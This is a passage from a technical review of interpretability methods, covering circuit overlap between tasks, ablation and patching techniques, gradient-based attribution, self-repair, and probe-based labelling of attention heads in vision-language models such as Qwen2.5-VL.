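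Both forms of arithmetic and both conversion tasks use the same set of expressions. In all four tasks, the two inputs in a pair have the same number of tokens, and their correct answers start with different tokens.

Kisako and colleagues define a circuit as the top 2.5% of the connections between components. Most pairs of circuits had little structural overlap, except for the two forms of arithmetic and the two conversion tasks. Arithmetic and conversion did not overlap much, even though they used the same expressions.

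They also measured each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on the corrupted input. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where the arithmetic circuit scores 0.60 on its own task:

| Other task | Its own circuit's score | Arithmetic circuit's score on it | Its circuit's score on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in words | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
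| Writing an expression in words | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Turning words into digits | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Finding the first term to calculate | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Finding the head word in a sentence | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Subject and verb agreement | 1.13 | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for arithmetic in digits and in words are nearly interchangeable, and conclude that vocabulary alone doesn't determine the arithmetic circuit. This counts against the idea that "5" and "five" depend on separate heads. It doesn't rule out heads that write numbers in any form, which matter more for counting. Basile and colleagues found a head in Mistral-7B, a text-only model, whose main words were 9, 1, 3, 7 and "five". A head like that would serve both forms of arithmetic. A test for such heads would have the model do a calculation and then answer with something other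 than a number, such as whether the result is odd or even.

The effect of the instruction is less clear than the low structural overlap suggests. The circuit for writing an expression in words scores 0.48 on arithmetic, 80% of what arithmetic's own circuit achieves, even though its task involves no calculation. Transfer in the other direction is only 41%. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the conversion tasks may need fewer than 2.5% of the connections, and that the extra ones happen to help with arithmetic. When they used the smallest circuit that reached a score of 0.85 on its own task, the conversion circuits transferred less.

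The separation between arithmetic and language is also asymmetric. The arithmetic circuit scores only −0.01 to 0.07 on the three purely linguistic tasks, but the circuits for those tasks score 0.23 to 0.29 on arithmetic, which is 38% to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much of this arithmetic performance any set of connections can recover.

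Results also depend on how much of the answer is scored. The main scores use only the first token, which in both conversion tasks is normally the start of the first number in the expression, so for those tasks they measure something close to copying. Kisako and colleagues rescored four tasks in Qwen3-8B using complete answers. Scores for arithmetic in words changed little, but most linguistic circuits did worse at finding the first term to calculate, so scoring only the first token had made them look more capable than they were.

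Some of the numbers need caution. Qwen3-8B solves only 36.8% of the word problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 11.4%, so their circuits for that task describe models that usually fail at it. Scores can also be inflated when the clean and corrupted inputs produce similar results. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for turning words into digits scores 1.14 on finding the head word in a sentence, and that task's own circuit scores 1.26. The two tasks might share something, since both involve copying from the prompt, but values above 1 are hard to interpret. Kisako and colleagues also used only one method for finding circuits, and results from text may not carry over to images.

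### Building the image pairs

A corrupted image should change the answer and as little else as possible. For counting, Che and colleagues use pairs of dot images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. If patching a head shifts the answer, the head must carry information that depends on the two extra dots.

A head that appears to respond to the number of dots could instead be responding to the amount of black on the canvas. Researchers can control for this by making pairs with equal areas. For example, three dots with a radius of 5.2 pixels cover about as much canvas as five with a radius of 4. But dot size then varies with number, so the model could use size instead. Mixing pairs of equal area with pairs of equal dot size would help, because only heads that respond to number should score highly on both.

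The four-task design needs a different edit for each question. Researchers could replace the numeral, recolour it, add a polygon without changing which colour is most common, or recolour polygons without changing their number. The edits also provide controls. Recolouring the numeral shouldn't affect the count, so a head that scores highly for counting when only the numeral's colour changes is probably reacting to any change in the image.

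Adding random noise to an image's vectors, as earlier work on BLIP did, is easier than building matched inputs but has three drawbacks. Noise produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's components may behave unusually. It also damages colour, number and shape together, so patching identifies heads that help with vision in general. These heads will appear on the list for every visual task and inflate the overlap. Finally, noise doesn't point to a specific wrong answer, which makes it hard to measure a shift from one answer to another.

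Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced noise with semantic image pairs, which differ in one meaningful element. A puppy lying on grass might be paired with a goat lying on grass, or a happy face with an angry one. They took the pairs from three existing datasets, one covering subjects, verbs and objects, another covering the states of objects, and a third covering facial expressions. The model had to choose between two options named in the question, and for BLIP the correct option came first in half of the prompts.

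In BLIP, patching the MLPs pointed to the early and middle layers with semantic pairs, but only to the last layer with noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the first result more reliable because other studies of transformers also emphasize the middle layers. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, since nobody knows the right answer for BLIP. A second set of pairs provides better evidence. They made these by using an image generator to repaint one element of a picture, for instance putting a man on a chair instead of on sand, and the results were very similar to those from the existing datasets.

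Neither kind of pair is perfectly matched. Photographs of a puppy and a goat also differ in background and pose, and the generator sometimes adds errors such as extra fingers. These flaws matter more for counting than for recognizing an animal, because any additional object changes the correct count. Synthetic images are therefore safer for counting, and repeating the test with photographs can show whether the result holds beyond simple shapes.

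Golovanevsky and colleagues also found heads that had large effects in all three datasets, which they call universal attention heads. A head qualifies if its effect is consistently more than two standard deviations above the average. BLIP has three. One matters when either the image or the text changes, one only when the image changes, and one only when the text changes. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main text lists seven heads that matter for both kinds of change. The exact set is uncertain because an appendix gives the number of universal heads as six, and the text and a table differ on whether one of the seven is head 2 or head 7 in layer 28.

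These heads may be universal only within a narrow range of tasks. All three datasets test recognition by having the model pick one of two named options, so the heads could be handling the question format. In LLaVA, they matter at the marker that opens the model's turn, where patching a single head changes the difference between the two answers' logits by up to 0.4. Patching at the correct option's position in the question changes it by at most 0.016 on average. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that the seven heads mostly spread attention away from a few uninformative image patches that otherwise dominate, which doesn't seem specific to any of the tasks.

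Heads like these can raise the overlap between any two visual tasks. If two tasks each had twenty critical heads and shared only seven, all of this kind, their Jaccard similarity would still be 7/33, or 21%. Comparing only counting and mathematics would not show that the overlap came from these heads. Researchers can check for this by adding several unrelated tasks in the same format, identifying the heads that matter for all of them, and measuring the overlap again without those heads.

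## Scoring heads by intervention

Researchers can use matched images to give each head an importance score. Suppose a clean image has three triangles and a corrupted one has five. One measure of the answer is $M$, the logit of "three" minus the logit of "five". In this example, $M$ is 4 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one.

### Three kinds of ablation

The ablation score of head $h$ on image $x$ is

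$$S_h(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid a_h \leftarrow \tilde a_h)$$

where $a_h$ is the head's normal output and $\tilde a_h$ is the replacement. A positive score means that the head supports the correct answer, and a negative one that it works against it. Researchers average the score over many images. Each combination of head and image takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output), so scoring 784 heads on 500 images takes 392,000 passes.

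| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the head writes | Later layers receive unfamiliar input and malfunction |
| Mean | The head's average output over a dataset | Whatever varies across that dataset | The score depends on which dataset it is |
| Resample | The head's output on another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | The score depends on which input it is |

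These ablations can give opposite results for the same component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer that uses a known algorithm to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the position information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

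Mean ablation over counting images could miss heads that only establish that the answer is a number, just as it misses heads that respond only to a fixed prompt wording. Zero ablation would list these number heads as critical, and mean ablation over a dataset with mixed answer types would also detect them. The choice of ablation alone can therefore raise or lower the measured overlap between counting and mathematics.

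Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three ablations on one scale. They consider a single number inside the model, such as a neuron's activation, that takes one value on the clean input and another on its corrupted partner. If $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the clean one, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

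$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\mu - v)}{\Delta}$$

The clean value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's value −1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for the clean input, which has three triangles, and 2 for its partner, which has five. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −3, far past the partner's value. If the two values were 1 and −1, setting the activation to zero would give a dose of 0. Zero ablation can therefore neutralize one component and reverse another. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but it can still give extreme doses for pairs whose two values are close together. A head's output is a vector, so this calculation applies to one direction at a time.

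Zeroing several components at once can severely reduce a model's performance, whatever those components do. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the components that text models use to rate pieces of text. In Qwen2.5-7B they found one head and nine MLPs. Zeroing these cut the model's accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, but zeroing random sets of the same size and type cut it to 20.3% on average. Without this control, the drop to 48% would have been easy to misread as serious damage to medical knowledge.

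### Corrupting and restoring

Activation patching works in two directions. Researchers can insert a head's corrupted output into the clean run, to see whether this destroys the answer, or its clean output into the corrupted run, to see whether this brings the answer back. With $x'$ for the corrupted image, the two scores are

$$C_h = \frac{M(x) - M(x \mid a_h \leftarrow a_h(x'))}{M(x) - M(x')}, \qquad R_h = \frac{M(x' \mid a_h \leftarrow a_h(x)) - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

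A score of 1 means that the head accounts for the whole difference between the images, and 0 means that it accounts for none. The corrupting score $C_h$ is resample ablation with the matched partner as the other input. Each direction requires one pass per head and pair, plus one pass on each image to record the outputs.

The two directions can disagree completely. Imagine two heads, A and B, whose outputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one. A later layer combines them so that

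$$M = \min(4,\; 4a + 4b)$$

Either head, A or B, is enough to bring $M$ to its maximum of 4. Corrupting one leaves $M$ at 4, because the other still supplies everything the later layer can use. Corrupting both reduces $M$ to 0. Each head therefore has an ablation score of zero even though the two together carry the entire answer, and a list of critical heads based on those scores would omit both.

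Restoring does find them, since inserting A's clean output into the corrupted run raises $M$ from 0 to 4. But restoring one head at a time fails when the answer depends on two heads together, as in $M = 4ab$. In that case $M$ stays at 0 until both heads are restored, although corrupting either one is enough to bring it down to 0. Using both directions doubles the computation but covers both cases.

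Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a whole set of heads lets the clean signal travel onwards through connections outside the set. A full recovery therefore doesn't show that the set can do the task without the rest of the model.

### Estimating the scores from gradients

Tracing a full circuit means scoring both the components and the connections between them, called edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, an early text model that many of these studies use. Counting the same way gives about 400,000 for the backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, if heads that share keys and values also share the edges that feed them. Patching each edge separately on hundreds of images would take a great deal of compute.

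Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these scores at once. Because components' outputs add up in the residual stream, replacing the clean output $z_u$ of a component $u$ with its corrupted output $z'_u$, on the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ only, changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. For a small change, the effect on the model's loss is roughly the change multiplied by the slope:

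$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $s$ is the clean input, and the loss $L$ is $-M$. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input of $v$, and $\top$ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and summed. A positive score means that corrupting the edge should reduce $M$. The estimate needs one forward pass on each input and one backward pass, however many edges there are. To score a whole head, researchers use the gradient at the head's output.

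The typical error comes from measuring the slope at only one point. In the example with two redundant heads, the clean image is on the flat part of the curve, where a small change in either head does not affect $M$. The slope there is zero, so each head's score is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over $m$ points between the corrupted and the clean input:

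$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted inputs. If only the image changes, they differ only at the image tokens, so the method would run the backbone on blends of two images' tokens that might be unlike anything the vision encoder produces. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. A variant that blends activations inside the model also has to repeat the steps for each layer.

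The table shows head A's score, in logits, under each method for the two-head examples. Head B's scores are identical. The EAP-IG scores are for the case where both heads' outputs rise in proportion to the clean image's share of the blend.

| Method | Either head is enough | The answer needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting A | 0 | 4 |
| Restoring A | 4 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 1.6 | 2.4 |
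| EAP-IG, very many steps | 2 | 2 |

EAP-IG detects the heads in both cases, and with enough steps it divides the total effect of 4 equally between them.

The results were more mixed when Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six text tasks in a real model, GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full list of edges less accurately than EAP did. It still agreed better with exact patching on roughly the top 50 edges, which was often enough to produce a more faithful circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP.

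*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested these approaches on more models. It measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and calculated the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so zero is the best score. The results below are for indirect object identification, a common test in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

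| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, edges | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Exact patching did much worse than its approximations on the Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because it needs so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. The two effects can clearly differ when components are redundant.

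The last two rows are the closest to studies of attention heads, which score whole components. The results in these rows are poor partly because Mueller and colleagues, when measuring a circuit's size, count every edge that leaves an included head. The results suggest that a ranking of heads describes a circuit crudely, but they don't show that the ranking is wrong.

### Backup heads and self-repair

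Redundancy of this kind also occurs in trained models. When researchers ablate the heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the name in indirect object identification, backup heads take over. McGrath and colleagues report in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that during factual recall in Chinchilla 7B, a larger text model, ablating one attention layer similarly caused another to have a larger effect.

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), measure how much later components compensate for ablating a head. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct answer without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3, and an importance score based on ablation would be 0.2. If self-repair occurs on one task but not the other, the head could count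 as critical for only one of them, even though its direct effect is 0.5 on both.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing actually gets repaired. On their account, some later components push against the correct answer even in an undamaged model, in proportion to the signal from an earlier component. Removing the signal also removes the push, which looks like compensation. They express this as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

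where $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct answer when the earlier component is at dose $\lambda$. The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a component that pushes back, which they call a counterweight, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the signal.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four text models, where one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation in results at doses in between, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on indirect object identification followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

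But a straight line is equally consistent with plain redundancy. In the example with heads A and B, A contributes nothing while B is intact. As B's output falls from 1 to 0, A's contribution rises in a straight line from 0 to 4, although it is never negative. The negative contributions of several units in the undamaged model are better evidence for the counterweight account. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because these units write or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for a model's components in general.

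Under both accounts, ablating one head at a time underestimates the importance of some heads. Testing every pair of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B would take 306,936 combinations per image. A faster approach is to ablate all the critical heads together and then score the remaining ones again, which takes only one more sweep. Heads that become important in the second sweep are candidate backups. All of this evidence on self-repair comes from text models, so we don't know how common backups are in visual tasks.

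### What to measure in the answer

Importance scores also depend on whether researchers track logits, probabilities or accuracy. Suppose that "three" and "five" are the only plausible answers, and that ablating a head reduces the logit difference ("three" minus "five") by 2. If the difference starts at 6, the probability of "three" falls from 99.8% to 98.2%, and the answer stays the same. If it starts at 1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%, and the answer changes. The head has the same effect on the logits in both cases, but judged by probability or accuracy, it would look trivial in the first and essential in the second.

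Colour naming is so easy that scoring heads by accuracy or probability would probably reveal few critical ones. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference, following earlier experiments by Zhang and Nanda. Hanna and colleagues also prefer it when there is one correct answer, because probabilities can hide components that reduce performance. When many answers are correct, they use probabilities because these, unlike logits, can be added up.

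The logit difference has a drawback too, because it misses heads that raise the logits of all number words equally. Such a head's effects on "three" and "five" cancel out, but it would score highly if researchers tracked the logit of "three" alone, or its probability over the whole vocabulary. These heads could therefore appear on the lists for counting and mathematics under one metric but not another.

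### From scores to a list of critical heads

Researchers can turn scores into a list of heads by taking the top $k$, setting a threshold, or finding the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. Taking the top $k$ gives lists of equal length even when the tasks depend on different numbers of heads. A threshold lets the length vary, but the result depends on the scale of the scores. In Che and colleagues' counting study, a threshold of 0.05 selected 43 heads, while 0.5 would have selected four.

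The following invented scores for five heads show how much the rule can matter:

| Head | Counting | Colour naming |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| S | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| T | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The two tasks have no heads in common among their top two, but share Q, R and S among their top four. A threshold of 0.2 selects three heads for counting and none for colour naming. Dividing each task's scores by the clean-corrupted difference in $M$ makes a common threshold more reasonable, but doesn't determine what that threshold should be.

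Researchers also have to decide what to do with heads that work against the answer. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, which keeps edges with strongly negative scores. Mueller and colleagues separate the goal of finding which components help from the goal of explaining the model's full behaviour. The first requires keeping only the positive scores, and the second requires the negative ones too. A list of only helpful heads for one task shouldn't be compared with a list for another task that also includes harmful heads.

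The faithfulness rule has the advantage of testing the components together. Hanna and colleagues build circuits backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. This avoids the dead ends that can result from taking the highest-scoring edges overall, and it produced more faithful circuits. They then use the smallest circuit that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance.

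Redundancy can also make two tasks appear to use different heads when they use the same ones. If either head A or head B is enough, the smallest faithful circuit contains only one of them, and small differences in the data may determine which. The procedure could then select A for one task and B for the other, even if the model uses both for each.

The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers measure it. The published circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original test. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit by ablating edges rather than whole components, its median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions the circuit specifies, lowered the score. On some prompts the score was in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and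 still match the model very poorly on single examples.

### How stable are the results?

A list of critical heads is an estimate from a sample of inputs, and another sample could give a different list. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three text tasks. They computed exact scores for every edge in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often close to half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

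They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits from random resamples of the same dataset, drawn with replacement, had an average pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling with replacement leaves out about a third of the examples and repeats others, which may be why it produced less similar circuits than new data did.

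The individual similarities behind these averages vary widely. For the Llama models, resampling gave similarities between 0.33 and 0.42 on two tasks and between 0.66 and 0.69 on the third. GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but its circuit for that task had only one edge. Without that case, the average for resampling would be 0.50.

Changing the method sometimes made an even bigger difference. For each task, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven settings with a reference circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On a task about choosing a later year, the similarity was 0.086 when they combined scores by their median instead of their sum and used patching instead of mean ablation. On indirect object identification, one variant of the gradient method produced a circuit with a similarity of 0.071. On subject-verb agreement, however, every setting had a similarity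 of at least 0.53.

Many of these circuits are too small to describe the model well. For indirect object identification, the seven settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, whose answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs. Larger and more faithful circuits might be more stable. The circuits also seem to share a stable core. Across 330 circuits for GPT-2 small with varied settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared, and seven of those appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

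Feldhus and colleagues got more reassuring results for rating text, using five models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Circuits from paraphrased instructions overlapped about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data, and only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably reduced the overlap. In the larger models, the top edges varied between samples but mostly connected the same components. This suggests that lists of components are more stable than lists of edges, which would make comparisons of heads more reliable. But the shared components were mostly MLPs, so the study offers little direct evidence about heads.

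Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard similarity of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Repeated sampling can also improve the list of heads. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in a competition based on the MIB benchmark. For colour naming, such filtering would drop any heads that made the top twenty only through noise.

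## Labelling heads with probes and attention patterns

Intervention scores mark a head as critical for counting if altering it changes the model's count. Other researchers run the model normally, record what every head does, and label a head as perceptual or mathematical based on what a classifier can read from its output or which parts of the input it attends to. This takes little compute, since a single pass yields data on all the heads. It also gives researchers sets of heads to compare, much like the lists of critical heads that interventions produce.

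### Questions split into labelled steps

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, built a dataset called CogVision. They gave 2,000 questions from nine benchmarks, with their correct answers, to GPT-4.1, which split each question into steps. Each step is a subquestion with a short answer and one of eight function labels. Three annotators removed questions with incoherent steps and corrected the labels. OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with 38.78% of the step answers, and an annotator settled those cases. This left 1,409 questions and 5,744 steps.

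One question asks for an odds ratio from a table of patients. The steps are to read four numbers from the image (high-level visual reception), recall the formula (language knowledge recall), calculate the ratio as 16 (math reasoning) and pick option B (decision-making).

| Function | What a step asks for | Share of training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level visual reception | Colour, shape, size, position | 8.7% |
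| High-level visual reception | Objects, patterns, scene structure | 27.4% |
| Visual knowledge recall | Known facts about how things look | 8.8% |
| Language information extraction | Relevant information in the text | 11.8% |
| Language knowledge recall | Facts that need no image | 9.2% |
| Math reasoning | Counting, arithmetic, comparison | 12.4% |
| Inference | Something not directly stated | 11.8% |
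| Decision-making | A choice among options | 9.9% |

Counting is ambiguous here too. The paper's main text puts it under math reasoning, but the appendix includes number among the low-level visual features, so an annotator could give "How many triangles are there?" either label.

### A probe for every head and function

Jiang and colleagues had six models answer the steps one at a time, with the earlier steps and their answers in the prompt. A text model picked out the most informative tokens of each answer, such as "fire" and "hydrant", and the researchers averaged each head's output over those tokens. They attached the average output of all the heads in the same layer and trained a probe on the result:

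$$p = \sigma\!\left(\theta^\top [\,\bar x_{l,h}\,;\,\bar x_l\,]\right)$$

Here $\bar x_{l,h}$ is the averaged output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\bar x_l$ is the layer average, $\theta$ contains the probe's learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Each head has a separate probe for each function, for a total of 6,272 probes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A math probe, for example, learns to distinguish correctly answered math steps from an equal number of correctly answered steps of other kinds, so guessing would be right half the time. Jiang and colleagues rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on steps from 285 held-out questions.

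In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads reach an accuracy above 0.9. The share is about 2% each for high-level visual reception and math reasoning, and less than 1% for each of the other functions. Across all heads, scores for different functions generally correlate weakly. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the functions rely on partly separate heads.

Jiang and colleagues also report that 18% of the labelled heads serve more than one function, but they don't specify which lists of heads they used for this figure. Most of their experiments use the top 10% of heads for each function. If eight lists of that length were drawn at random, about 33% of the listed heads would appear on more than one, so 18% would mean less sharing than chance. The 0.9 cutoff gives much shorter lists, for which chance would give less than 5%, so 18% would mean more sharing than chance.

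The probe's accuracy is hard to interpret. Every head in a layer gets the same layer average, so a head with an uninformative output can still score as well as that average allows. The probe also uses head outputs recorded while the model writes its answer, and the answers to math steps mostly contain numbers. If a head's output only indicates that the model has written a number, the probe could use it to separate math steps from most others, even though the head does no arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues checked that the subquestions for different functions overlap in wording and length, but the answers could still differ in type.

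### Masking the labelled heads

To test the labels, Jiang and colleagues masked the top 10% of heads for each function by multiplying their outputs by a factor such as 0.001, which is close to zero ablation. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the percentage of answers preserved after masking in two models, judged by similarity of wording and meaning.

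| Function | 3B model, random heads | 3B model, labelled heads | 7B model, random heads | 7B model, labelled heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level visual reception | 86.06 | 16.67 | 89.51 | 73.83 |
| Math reasoning | 89.76 | 0.00 | 72.94 | 72.55 |
| Decision-making | 71.88 | 4.69 | 79.19 | 27.03 |

The results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fit the claim that these heads are essential. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking the math heads harmed math steps no more than masking random heads did. Jiang and colleagues describe the differences as significant in nearly all cases, but 11 of their 48 comparisons have p-values above 0.05.

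A score of zero can also mean that the model has stopped responding sensibly. In one published example, masking the heads for language information changed a correct answer to "Your answer here", apparently a placeholder from the prompt. In a more informative example, the model had to add six purple cylinders to the three in an image. With its math heads masked, it listed three cylinders, stated that there were two, and then correctly added six to get eight. Since the model miscounted but added correctly, the example suggests that at least some of these "math" heads matter for counting.

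The layer average also affects the masking results. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the top math heads left 85.37% of answers intact when Jiang and colleagues trained the probes without the layer average, compared with 2.43% when they included it. They see this as a reason to include it. But including it also favours heads from the same few layers, and removing many heads from one layer may do more damage than removing the same number from across the model. Masking random heads from matching layers would be a fairer control.

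Jiang and colleagues also compared functions directly in two tests. In the first, masking a function's heads harmed that function more than masking another function's heads did. In the second, they replaced the labelled heads' outputs with outputs from steps of a different function. This left about 10% to 13% of language knowledge recall answers correct, compared with 57% after masking, so outputs from another function evidently did more harm than missing outputs.

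Jiang and colleagues then looked for a hierarchy by masking the heads for an early function and testing the later steps of the same question. They included the model's own answers to the early steps in the prompt for the later ones. They counted only steps that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had originally answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. They report no results for masking random heads in this experiment, so the last row gives a rough baseline from the main masking experiment.

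| Heads masked | Math steps | Decision steps | Inference steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge recall | 50.00 | 54.55 | 54.17 |
| Language knowledge recall | 16.67 | 56.25 | 65.22 |
| Language information extraction | 22.22 | 57.89 | 51.61 |
| Low-level visual reception | 27.27 | 72.73 | 59.09 |
| High-level visual reception | 33.96 | 64.29 | 53.95 |
| Random heads (main experiment) | 65.85 | 63.44 | 85.32 |

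Jiang and colleagues conclude that early functions support later reasoning and single out decision-making as especially affected. Decision-making is the least convincing case against the random baseline, because two of its five scores are above 63.44. The drops in math and inference look real, but they could still come from wrong early answers in the prompt, which would mislead a model even if its reasoning heads worked perfectly. Supplying the correct early answers with the heads still masked would separate these explanations.

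Results on other benchmarks vary by model. Masking the high-level visual heads lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 54% to 7% on OK-VQA, which tests outside knowledge about images, but the other five models' scores changed by at most 3 points. On Clevr-Math, masking the math heads lowered two models' scores from above 90% to 13% or less but raised InternVL3-2B's from 20% to 29%.

### A version for spatial questions

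*Attention in Space* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to spatial reasoning. Its dataset, CogVSR, has 1,142 questions and 3,759 steps from four spatial benchmarks. The list of functions includes spatial perception (where things are) and relational reasoning (how they relate). A step can now have several labels, so saying where a dog stands relative to a horse counts as both spatial perception and high-level visual perception.

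The probes changed as well. Instead of training one per head, Ma and colleagues trained a single classifier on all the heads together. The importance of head $h$ for function $c$ is

$$I_h^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial \bar x_h}\cdot \bar x_h\right]$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the classifier's score for the function and $\bar x_h$ is the head's averaged output. This multiplies the output by the classifier's sensitivity to it. A head no longer gets full credit for information that the classifier takes from other heads, but the score describes what the classifier uses, which may differ from what the vision-language model uses.

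Fewer than 9% of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B have a score above 0.001, and Ma and colleagues find noticeably fewer heads for the two spatial functions than for the others. They suggest that this scarcity helps explain why these models are bad at spatial questions. On spatial perception steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.69% with the spatial perception heads masked and 80.04% with random heads masked. However, the paper also gives 80.04% for the unmodified model, and several other random-masking scores are identical to the unmodified model's. One of the two sets may be mislabelled, which makes the control hard to trust.

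On VSR, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about images, masking the spatial heads reduced three models' accuracy from 62–66% to 18–24%. A model that had lost only its spatial information should still get about half right by guessing, so scores this low suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

Ma and colleagues also drew boxes around the objects in each image and masked the detected regions. With both changes, InternVL3-2B's spatial perception score rose from 61.37% to 71.82%. In two other models, the number of spatial and relational heads increased, which Ma and colleagues describe as activating latent spatial heads. The boxes may instead make positions so obvious that more heads carry information about them. In either case, the set of "spatial heads" changed while the model's weights stayed the same, so which heads get the label depends partly on the images.

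### Labels from attention

A simpler way to label a head is to add up its attention to image tokens, usually from the last token of the prompt. Researchers must choose how much attention makes a head visual. *ClearSight* (2025) calls the half of the heads in a layer that attend most to the image "visual perception heads". Applied to every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that rule would make 392 heads perceptual by definition.

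Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, measured the share of attention that goes to the image in nine versions of LLaVA, using counting questions with answers from 1 to 7. This share was high in the early layers, fell, then rose again in intermediate layers before declining. Drawing a box around the relevant region hardly changed which heads attended to the image, but additional heads did so when the question named the object. The pattern did not hold consistently on other benchmarks, so Bi and colleagues added a measure of how concentrated the attention is.

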